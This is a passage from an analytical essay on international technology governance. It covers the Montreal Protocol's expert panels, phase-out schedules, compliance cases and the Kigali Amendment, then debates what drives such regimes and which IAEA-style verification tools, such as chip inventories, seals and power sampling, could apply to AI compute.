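A weakness of this arrangement is that engineers assessing whether CFCs can be replaced have a reason to favor whatever their employers sell, whether CFCs or substitutes. In 1989 and 1990 the panel excluded employees of CFC producers, but invited them to join once their companies supported a phase-out and were working on alternatives. The parties never again barred a chemical's producers, even when some producers of methyl bromide and the solvent methyl chloroform opposed controls on their products.

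The panel now relies on rules of conduct. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, TEAP has about 18 to 22 members and each of its five committees has about 20, with roughly half from developing countries. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years. Members may not be current government representatives or take instructions from their governments or employers. They must disclose their interests and refuse significant gifts from anyone with business before the panel. TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote.

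TEAP's reports require consensus and must include minority views. The panel can tell governments what is technically possible and what it would cost, but it may not recommend policy. Its meetings are closed to observers, which lets engineers speak more freely about their companies' work but makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how well the conflict-of-interest rules work. Members are unpaid volunteers, so the panel depends on employers and governments being willing to spare them.

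### Cleaning circuit boards

The electronics industry is an example of what the committees could find out. Before soldering a circuit board, manufacturers coat it with flux, which removes oxide from the metal so that the solder sticks. Flux leaves a residue that can corrode the board, and in the 1980s manufacturers usually washed it off with CFC-113. American military specifications in effect required this, and many civilian firms followed them.

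The solvents committee included engineers from companies that bought CFC-113 and had no interest in protecting its sales. They needed circuit boards that worked, which did not require another chemical with the same properties. Some firms switched to water and detergent, and others to terpenes, solvents from citrus peel or pine. Still others changed the flux so that it left too little residue to need washing off. The American armed forces tested the alternatives with industry and the Environmental Protection Agency, and then relaxed their specifications. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, had stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992 and said that it had saved money.

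Companies could manage without CFCs sooner than the lack of commercial substitutes in 1987 suggested, because many uses did not need a new chemical. The treaty helped by setting a date, because an engineer at an electronics firm had little reason to question a cheap and reliable solvent until the firm knew that the supply would shrink.

### London and Copenhagen

The panels' first reports, in 1989, gave governments two reasons to go further. The scientists found that even if every country obeyed the Protocol, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double or triple during the next century. The technology panel found that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

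The European Community decided in March 1989 to seek a complete phase-out by 2000, and about eighty governments endorsed that goal in Helsinki two months later, before the panels had finished their assessments. TEAP's history naturally presents the tightening as a success for the panels, but their contribution was to show that a date governments had already chosen was realistic, and to identify other chemicals that would have undone much of the benefit if the treaty had ignored them.

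The table gives the rules for developed countries. Where it says that use ends, this means new production and imports, apart from exempted uses.

| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Cut by half from mid-1998 | Ends by 2000 | Ends by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze | Ends by 2000 | Ends by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Ends by 2000 | Ends by 1996 |
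| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Ends by 2005 | Ends by 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | Reporting only | Cap from 1996, ends by 2030 |
| Methyl bromide | No limit | No limit | Freeze from 1995 |

HCFCs, or hydrochlorofluorocarbons, are relatives of CFCs that mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Many companies adopted them as a temporary replacement.

The panels had a clearer influence on the Copenhagen decisions. In 1990 the parties asked TEAP how soon it would be technically feasible to stop using methyl chloroform, and what that would cost. The next assessment found that rich countries could give up nearly all the controlled chemicals years ahead of the London deadlines, and at Copenhagen governments made the deadline for methyl chloroform nine years earlier. Fear also played a part. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic, and within days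 President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline for CFCs forward to the end of 1995.

The 1987 text allowed governments to act on such findings quickly. Most treaties change only through amendments, which bind a country only if it ratifies them. For chemicals already on the list, the parties to the Protocol can instead agree on an adjustment, which binds every member, including any that voted against it, about six months after official notice. The parties must first seek consensus. If they could not reach it, the 1987 rules required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' total consumption of the listed chemicals, which gave large consumers a great deal of power. In London the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

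The parties set earlier dates for CFCs and halons through adjustments, but adding new chemicals and the Fund required amendments, which took longer. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. The 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987 had been due to apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it, so governments that wanted weaker controls had to win a vote.

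A complete ban also needs exceptions. At Copenhagen the parties agreed to exempt essential uses, meaning those that health, safety or the functioning of society depended on and that had no acceptable alternative. A government must apply for the exemption, TEAP assesses the application, and the parties decide. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers, because companies had to test any new propellant on patients before they could sell it. The last of these exemptions ended in the mid-2010s. Halons needed almost no exemptions, because users could recycle the gas from old fire extinguishers.

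The treaty has kept growing. The Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has one article of controls and one annex of chemicals, while its current version, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has five annexes of chemicals and ten more control articles.

### Countries that missed their deadlines

The parties adopted a provisional procedure for dealing with violations in 1990 and a permanent one at Copenhagen. A case can start when another member complains, the Secretariat points out a problem in a country's figures, or the country reports itself. A committee of ten governments reviews the case and recommends a response. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in controlled chemicals with other members.

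Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Its economy had collapsed, and its factories supplied several other former Soviet republics. The committee asked for a phase-out schedule and regular data, and the parties restricted Russia's exports while supporting international aid. Russia closed its last CFC plants at the end of 2000, with money from Western governments. Birmpili writes that this general approach "facilitated compliance rather than punishing non-compliance". It works best when a government admits it has a problem, as Russia did.

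### The rise in CFC-11

Governments report their own figures, so the Protocol's accounts leave out any factory that a government has not found or does not want to mention. But chemists can measure how much CFC-11 is in the atmosphere and how fast that amount is falling, and use this to work out how much is still being emitted. The air held about five million tonnes in the 2010s, and sunlight destroys about 2 per cent of that a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, another 50,000 must have been emitted. If it falls by only 35,000, emissions must have risen to 65,000.

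In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators should have shrunk a little each year. The team calculated that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A growing difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres suggested a northern source, and other pollutants that arrived with the CFC-11 at a station in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

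Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to narrow down the source. They recorded short peaks of CFC-11 when the wind blew from a factory district. Matthew Rigby and colleagues ran weather models backwards from those peaks and reported in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because much of the world had no station near enough to detect it.

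In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese manufacturers of insulating foam admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. This was a likely explanation for the rise in emissions. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. The parties asked their panels for further analysis but made no formal finding against China. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before 2012, and emissions from eastern China had also fallen sharply.

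The case showed that people could cheat under the Protocol for several years, but that cheating was hard to conceal. The measurements that revealed it came from research networks, not from a system governments had set up to detect cheating, and the stations that located the Chinese emissions happened to be downwind.

### Recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment gave the same dates, and around 2045 for the Arctic. In 2018 Birmpili gave later dates, about 2050 for the ozone layer as a whole and 2070 for Antarctica.

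Recovery is slow because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average. Even if nobody releases any more, about 45 per cent of what is there now will remain in forty years. The 1980 level is a convenient benchmark for recovery, but CFCs had already been accumulating for decades by then. According to TEAP's history, a full return to natural conditions is at least several hundred years away.

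### The Kigali Amendment

Industry replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By 2016, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, largely because of the Protocol's success. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that the agreement could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

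The accounting works as it does for CFCs, but each gas is weighted by how much it warms the climate compared with carbon dioxide. A common air-conditioning mixture, half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, has a weighting of about 2,088, while pure HFC-32 has a weighting of 675. A manufacturer that switches from the mixture to the same amount of pure HFC-32 therefore cuts its contribution to its country's total by about two-thirds.

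Governments also gave different groups different schedules, which Birmpili sets out.

| | Developed countries | Most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Further cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
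| Final level | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet republics have smaller early cuts. Developing countries measure their cuts from a baseline in the 2020s that includes an allowance for the HCFCs they were still using, so they have considerable room for growth. Even so, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. HFCs remain difficult to replace in some uses, including inhalers, whose makers switched from CFCs to HFCs and now have to change propellants again.

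According to allAfrica's news report *Rwanda*, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026, and Iran, Iraq and Ukraine were among those that had not.

The parties returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, and money was the main dispute. allAfrica reported during the talks that TEAP had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) attributes the same range to the Environmental Investigation Agency.) Governments agreed on $695 million early on the last morning. Only $360 million of that is new, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

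The total is a little over half of the lower estimate and well below the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The large amount left over gives some support to the American position at the previous year's meeting. The Environmental Investigation Agency says the United States repeatedly called the record sum too high and doubted that the Fund's committee would approve much more than half of it. But slow early spending does not mean countries will need less later, and most developing countries face their first HFC cut in 2029.

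The meeting also discussed HFC-23, another gas for which air measurements indicate considerably higher emissions than governments report. HFC-23 is a by-product of making other chemicals, and a tonne of it warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The parties asked the scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, mainly in the global South, because the lack of stations had left much of the extra CFC-11 untraced. They could not agree on the terms for host countries and adopted no decision.

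## Was public alarm what produced these regimes?

In most of the cases so far, the public was frightened before governments acted. But the time between the alarm and a government mandate ranged from about five months to thirteen years, and two of the technical designs that governments ordered failed.

| Case | Alarm | Mandate | Technical design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 plan | August 1945 (Hiroshima) | January 1946: a UN commission to make proposals | January to March 1946 | No agreement |
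| Test ban | March 1954 (Bravo) | Spring 1958: talks between experts, but no promise to stop testing | July and August 1958 | System never built; partial ban in 1963 without it |
| NPT safeguards | No single event; governments worried from the late 1950s | 1968, in force from March 1970 | June 1970 to April 1971 | Still in use |
| American spray-can ban | September 1974 | 1975, subject to a scientific review | Very little; substitutes existed | Ban in 1978, after most companies had switched |
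| Montreal Protocol | September 1974, then May 1985 (ozone hole) | March 1985 to negotiate, September 1987 to cut | Accounting rules in 1987, expert panels from October 1988 | A 50 per cent cut became a phase-out |

Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs in June 1974, but it got wide publicity only that September, at a conference of the American Chemical Society (Haas 1992, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*).

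The NPT fits the three-stage claim least well, because no single event frightened the public into demanding it. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not stop that spread.

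### Commitment before design

Experts produced the two designs that governments went on to use, for NPT safeguards and the Montreal panels, after states had made binding commitments. In 1946 and 1958, experts had to design controls for governments that had not agreed to accept any.

This order would plausibly help because a government that has not yet committed itself can treat any technical doubt as grounds for refusing. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists drew opposite conclusions from the same explosions, and each side's conclusion suited the government that had sent it. In 1970 delegates to the Safeguards Committee argued just as hard about inspectors' hours and access, but hardly anyone still disputed whether to have inspectors.

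However, the cases differed in intrusiveness as well as order. The 1946 and 1958 designs would have sent foreigners into the territory of a rival superpower, whereas NPT safeguards exempted both superpowers and the Montreal Protocol had no inspectors. Perhaps these lighter demands explain both why governments committed early to the NPT and the Montreal Protocol and why the design work went well.

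The division is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. West Germany and Japan signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they had seen the safeguards, so the countries that mattered most were only partly committed. The Group of Scientific Experts is a counterexample, because it designed much of the test-ban treaty's seismic network before governments began negotiating the treaty.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the events of 1946 are a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials made each decision and not reading too much into the plan's failure. The same caution applies to a pattern drawn from four cases.

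### Experts and interpreters

If public alarm did not produce the Montreal Protocol, scientists are the obvious alternative. Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of specialists and officials who understand a problem the same way and agree on what to do about it. He draws on more than thirty-five interviews he conducted between 1988 and 1990 and on files from UNEP and the State Department. In his account, members of the network gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained control of some of the channels through which officials made decisions. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation facing every other government and company.

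If Haas is right, governments should act when the network reaches them, even if the public is calm. The mandate to negotiate fits this well, because it predated the news of the ozone hole. Tolba's use of the modellers' agreement at Würzburg also fits.

The early 1980s are harder for Haas to explain, because the American government adopted no new controls on CFCs even though scientists had been advising it since the mid-1970s. Experts also still disagreed on some points in 1987. The two claims that worried people most, both from 1985, were that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring and that there had been a large loss worldwide. According to *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, scientists did not resolve these claims until the year after governments adopted the Protocol.

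Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear arms control in the same 1992 issue of *International Organization*. The 1959 test-ban talks count against the theory in that field, because scientists with much the same training divided along national lines.

*Ozone discourses* (Litfin, 1994) focuses more on how people presented findings that were still uncertain, and gives the main role to "knowledge brokers", who interpreted the research for policymakers. According to a review in India Environment Portal, *Science backs the politically correct*, Litfin sees knowledge and power as acting on each other, so that framing matters as much as the facts. One such framing was to count deaths generations into the future. The White House estimate of lives saved, which helped the case for a treaty, depended on it.

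Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that people pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin until 1986, when they began to picture it as a layer with a hole. Because the negotiators' models left the hole out, it could influence delegates only as a warning, not as a number in a forecast.

Litfin can therefore explain how governments acted before the science was settled, which Haas has difficulty explaining. But her account is hard to test. European and American delegates had seen the same pictures of the ozone hole by December 1986, and they still wanted very different treaties.

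### Companies and engineers

Commercial interests explain that disagreement better. Grundmann rejects the idea that science drives policy and traces the American position to the 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans. After the ban, American CFC producers complained that European producers had an unfair advantage in the world market. A treaty would remove that advantage, which may be why the American companies reconsidered their position in 1986 while the European ones went on citing scientific uncertainty.

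The clearest evidence that governments followed their companies dates from after 1987. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes two strategies for replacing CFCs. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded production of HCFCs while also developing HFCs. The British company ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and urged its government to support an early switch. By the early 1990s most European governments, with the exception of France, were campaigning to end HCFCs early. The United States and Europe had nearly reversed their positions since 1987, when the United States had demanded the strictest treaty, although both had the same science.

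Still, commercial advantage cannot have come first. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, when regulation seemed likely. It revived the programme only in 1986, spending more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the industry did not expect to sell the refrigerant HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it for the end of 1990. These dates suggest that the treaty forced a good deal of innovation, although Falkner, who emphasises companies' power over technology, thinks scholars give treaties too much credit for this.

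In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), the environmental policy scholar Parson explains why the engineers became so helpful. He begins with two 1979 studies of how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. The RAND Corporation estimated that the most it could cut, at any price, was 25 per cent, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated 50 per cent. In 1989 the Protocol's technology panel thought a cut of at least 95 per cent was possible worldwide.

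Companies held most of the knowledge needed to answer the question. In 1979 they had no reason to lend their best engineers to a study that might lead to restrictions on their products. After 1987 they had to make cuts anyway, and the panel gave them a chance to solve the problem with their competitors, protected from antitrust law. Parson reports that the panel's work was weaker on subjects where companies thought they could still block controls. Ten more years of research must account for some of the difference between the two answers, but the comparison is the best evidence that commitment should come before design, at least when industry has the expertise. The comparison doesn't explain why governments made the first commitment.

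### Would governments have acted anyway?

Some economists doubt that the first commitment changed much. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argue that countries cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s about as far as their own interests justified. Suppose cutting one tonne costs $10,000, and the harm avoided is worth $15,000 to one large rich country and $2,000 to each of twenty small ones. The large country will make the cut even if no other country does. None of the small countries will, although each tonne they cut would be worth $55,000 to the world.

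On this theory, emission cuts should rise with national income, and Murdoch and Sandler found that they did, almost in a straight line. Countries with more political and civil freedom also cut more. The American spray-can ban fits the theory because the United States adopted it without waiting for a treaty. The White House estimate that the benefits to Americans alone would far exceed the cost also fits.

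Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and that these estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. The way the compilers filled the gaps seems to have created a link between the cuts and income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with UNEP's figures, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

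Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the data governments had at the time, and that governments could respond only to that information. They added that UNEP's figures might also be misleading, because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before converting their plants. Their first point may explain what governments thought they were doing, but it is not evidence that emissions actually fell in that pattern.

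Other economists have reached the opposite conclusion about the Protocol. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions countries would have chosen with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified it and rejected the idea that countries were trying to leave the cost to others.

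American conduct in 1987 also counts against the theory. A government that gained so much from its own cuts should have been willing to make them alone, but at Montreal the United States insisted that nearly all the large producers ratify first. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence covers only the late 1980s, so it does not cover the later phase-out or the decisions of China and India to join, which came after rich countries had promised to pay.

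### Why the superpowers accepted nuclear limits

The United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to limit nuclear weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared these challenges could draw them into war. If so, they should have cooperated most readily on treaties that restricted other countries, and when new nuclear powers were appearing. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, a few years before the superpowers agreed on the NPT. But Ireland had started the process in 1958, before either test, and many countries without nuclear weapons wanted a treaty to restrain their neighbours.

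Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such agreements usually fail. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country's security. In other words, an agreement is possible only if

openness needed to show compliance ≤ openness a country can safely allow

In 1946 an agreement would have required inspectors to look almost everywhere, and Stalin would allow very little inspection. By 1963 the superpowers could detect each other's atmospheric tests from outside, so a partial ban required almost no inspection on either side's territory. A full ban still required visits to Soviet territory, and the superpowers dropped it. The theory explains later events less well, because both superpowers kept testing even once seismologists could monitor a full ban.

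Several of these explanations can be true at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and finds that governments have usually combined them. Its example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The partial test ban of 1963 is another example, because it reduced fallout, made weapons development harder for new nuclear states and let the American military keep testing underground.

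### How much did protest change?

A researcher who has taken part in protests about AI has tried to measure what earlier protest movements achieved, counting open letters and other public campaigning as protest. The researcher chose technologies backed by powerful commercial or strategic interests, spent a few hours reading about each, and estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of a particular outcome. For example, if CFC bans had a 60 per cent chance with protest and would have had a 45 per cent chance without it, protest added 15 points.

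| Outcome | Points added |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| European halt to approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's change | 5–15 |
| Stricter international controls on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one person's judgements, and the ranges have no statistical basis. The researcher originally subtracted the chance of each outcome without protest from 100 per cent, as if protest had made the outcome certain, until a reader pointed out that this exaggerated the effect. Another reader argued that hindsight hides some successes, because a technology that protesters stopped early tends to look as if it would have failed anyway. A third thought the cases were a poor guide to AI because AI companies can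 afford to spend far more on lobbying. The researcher replied that energy companies in Germany had failed to keep nuclear plants open even though they stood to gain about €73 billion from doing so.

Protest appears to have had its largest effects on decisions that one government, or a group of neighbouring governments, could take quickly. Its estimated effects on treaties, the subject of the three-stage claim, are among the smallest. The European case also shows that the public can become alarmed without a disaster. Genetically modified crops had caused no large-scale harm, but public opinion turned against them within a few years, after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy about food and biotechnology.

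### Alarms that led nowhere

All the cases in the first table ended in a treaty, a law or at least a serious proposal, which is why historians study them. A fair test of the three-stage claim would start with a list of alarms and count how many led to a regime.

Between the world wars, many people expected bombers to destroy cities, and reformers proposed putting aviation under international control. Governments never adopted these proposals, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the next best comparison with the nuclear plans of the 1940s. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but that restraint soon collapsed.

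People feared poison gas as well, yet European armies did not use it against each other on the battlefield in that war. In a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Scharre attributes the difference between gas and the bombing of civilians partly to the rules themselves. "No gas" is a simple rule, and each side could see at once if the other broke it. With a rule against bombing civilians, the sides could dispute what counted as a military target, and bombs could hit civilians by accident. Each side could also retaliate with gas. These explanations don't depend on how frightened people were.

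*The role of expertise in governance processes* compares a more recent example, forests, with ozone and climate change, since all three require countries to cooperate despite uncertainty. At Rio in 1992, governments agreed only on non-binding principles for forests. They also adopted a climate treaty, but the Paris Agreement of 2015 still leaves each country to set its own target. Climate agreements have been weaker than the ozone one even though scientists had studied carbon dioxide for much longer than CFCs. Grundmann attributes this mainly to the size of the task, since five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, while almost all energy use releases carbon dioxide.

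Governments have also created regimes without public alarm. Röhrlich's earliest example is the International Telegraph Union, founded in Paris in 1865 because telegraph lines crossed borders and countries needed common rules.

### What alarm changes

Alarm does seem to force governments to discuss subjects they would rather avoid, and it helped push Truman towards international control in 1945. It can also make inaction politically damaging. In 1983, at the height of the nuclear freeze campaign, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

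But frightened people can support opposite policies, as Americans did before and after the spy reports of 1946. Alarm also didn't help negotiators choose between three inspections a year and seven, or between a 20 per cent cut in CFCs and a 50 per cent one. Any agreement they reached on such questions depended on what their governments and industries would accept.

A government may also be able to calm the public with a less demanding measure than the regime its experts have designed. Once the partial test ban had eliminated most of the fallout, much of the public pressure for a full ban faded.

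## Which IAEA methods would work for AI chips?

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre more exactly than the IAEA can measure the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. They would find it much harder to learn whether a country had other chips somewhere else, or what the chips they had counted were calculating. The proposals for adapting safeguards to AI reflect this difference. Governments could start counting chips and visiting data centres fairly soon, but most methods of checking how someone uses a chip still need years of research.

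*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI counterparts. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", and thinks critics of the idea usually argue about the organisation as a whole without looking at its separate tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from deployable now to speculative. Ansari's ratings mainly reflect whether engineers could build a mechanism, while Krawec also considers who would have to cooperate, who would want to and how soon.

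| IAEA tool | Proposed counterpart for AI | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Developers report training runs, incidents and audits | Some laws already require reports; Krawec rates further voluntary reporting medium |
| Inventory | A list of each data centre's hardware; a registry of chips | Krawec rates the list low; Ansari rates the registry near-term |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres and chip stores | Ansari: deployable now |
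| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident enclosures and security processors | Ansari: needs research |
| Sampling | Power readings; records from randomly chosen chips | Ansari: coarse power readings deployable now, chip records need research |
| State-level evaluation | Comparing declarations, inspections and public sources | Krawec rates a public database high |

### Declarations and inventories

AI rules already use declarations. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But the EU relies on developers' own figures, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports do not replace outside verification.

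IAEA members can volunteer information that their agreements do not require, such as shipments of uranium ore concentrate, and can report every month or quarter instead of once a year. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly publish known cases of misuse, safety test results and their participation in outside audits. Many already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks. She gives this method a medium rating because companies would have to agree to it, though she thinks the prospect of stricter laws might persuade them. Companies have little reason to volunteer their most embarrassing information, so these reports would be most useful when inspectors could compare them with other evidence.

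Krawec proposes a confidential report on all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, and network and cooling equipment, as the equivalent of a plant's inventory of nuclear material. She rates this low because no international body has the power to demand it. Ansari is more optimistic about a registry that would track each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal, but he is judging its technical feasibility.

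Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors have to measure plutonium in solution or powder, always with some error, but a chip is a separate object with a serial number. If a data centre is supposed to have 50,000 chips and inspectors find 49,990, they can ask the operator about each of the ten missing chips. A repair or a clerical mistake may explain the gap, but inspectors don't have to work out whether it is measurement error. In this respect, chips are more like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, which inspectors have counted since the 1960s.

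An exact count still requires a reliable way to identify each chip. One candidate is a physical unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny accidental differences from manufacturing. Ansari notes that researchers have not yet established how secure and practical this would be.

### How many missing chips would matter?

The chip in the earlier example does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, would therefore need

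10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

Suppose a country declares one million of these chips and inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of them. The missing 10,000 would need about 289 days to complete the same run. If inspectors checked the inventory every three months, they would have several chances to notice the gap before the run finished. But 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so whether a 1 per cent gap is tolerable depends on what the agreement limits.

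The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is eight kilograms, however long someone keeps it, but the amount of computing that chips can do depends on both their number and how long they run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, equivalent to 32,000 chips for 90 days or 7,900 for a year. An agency that took stock only once a year would therefore have to detect any shortfall larger than about 7,900 chips, or 0.8 per cent of the million. Faster chips would lower that threshold, but the calculation assumes that all the missing chips run together continuously, with enough power, cooling and network equipment.

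An inventory covers only the chips that someone has declared. One data centre's records could be perfect while another went unreported, as with Iraq's uranium. A registry would reduce this problem by recording chips from the factory onward. By Ansari's count, fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced kinds of chips in 2023. Chips sold before the registry began would still have to be found.

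Location checks might help find chips that have left their declared site. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip was in the wrong part of the world, but not which building it was in, and it works only on chips that reply.

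### Inspections and seals

Physical inspection has the strongest precedent, and Ansari reports that specialists see no technological obstacle to regular visits to data centres. Inspectors could check serial numbers, compare the number of chips with the power supply and look for undeclared equipment. These inspections would take a lot of staff, and inspectors could not see what happens between visits. A more demanding system, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

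The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. These would work well on a warehouse of unused chips, because an intact seal would show that nobody had taken any out. They would be much less informative in a working data centre, because a chip in a sealed cabinet can still train any model its owner chooses, whereas plutonium cannot go into a bomb while it is sealed in a container. To be useful there, a seal would have to give some evidence of what the chip was doing.

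One proposal places a second processor between the AI chip and the rest of the computer, inside an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone broke in. This processor would count operations and keep an encrypted record of the work. Nvidia's H100 chip already has operation counters, but engineers included them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking an owner who wants to deceive. The H100 can also prove certain facts about its software to an outsider, although Ansari thinks this suits single chips better than a training run on thousands.

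Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, inspectors could start relying on the metering between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari thinks these devices should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence. They would not have to be impossible to break. Like a broken IAEA seal, a damaged enclosure would give inspectors a reason to look more closely, in this case at the chip's records. This would be useful only if inspectors arrived soon enough and had the right to ask for those records.

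### Sampling without dust

Environmental sampling works because enrichment plants leak uranium particles. A data centre gives off heat and uses a great deal of electricity, though neither is as specific a sign as those particles. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. If each of the 32,000 chips in the example drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would use nearly 300 times as much.

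Power readings could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they are a poor way to learn what it is used for, because climate modelling and drug research also keep large computers busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors relying on power readings would mistake other work for AI training.

Researchers have had better results when they added data on network traffic and how hard the chips are working. When operators cooperated, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But if 50 of every 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs and the software was wrong about 5 per cent of both kinds, it would flag about 48 undeclared runs and 48 other jobs, so half its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who are trying to disguise training.

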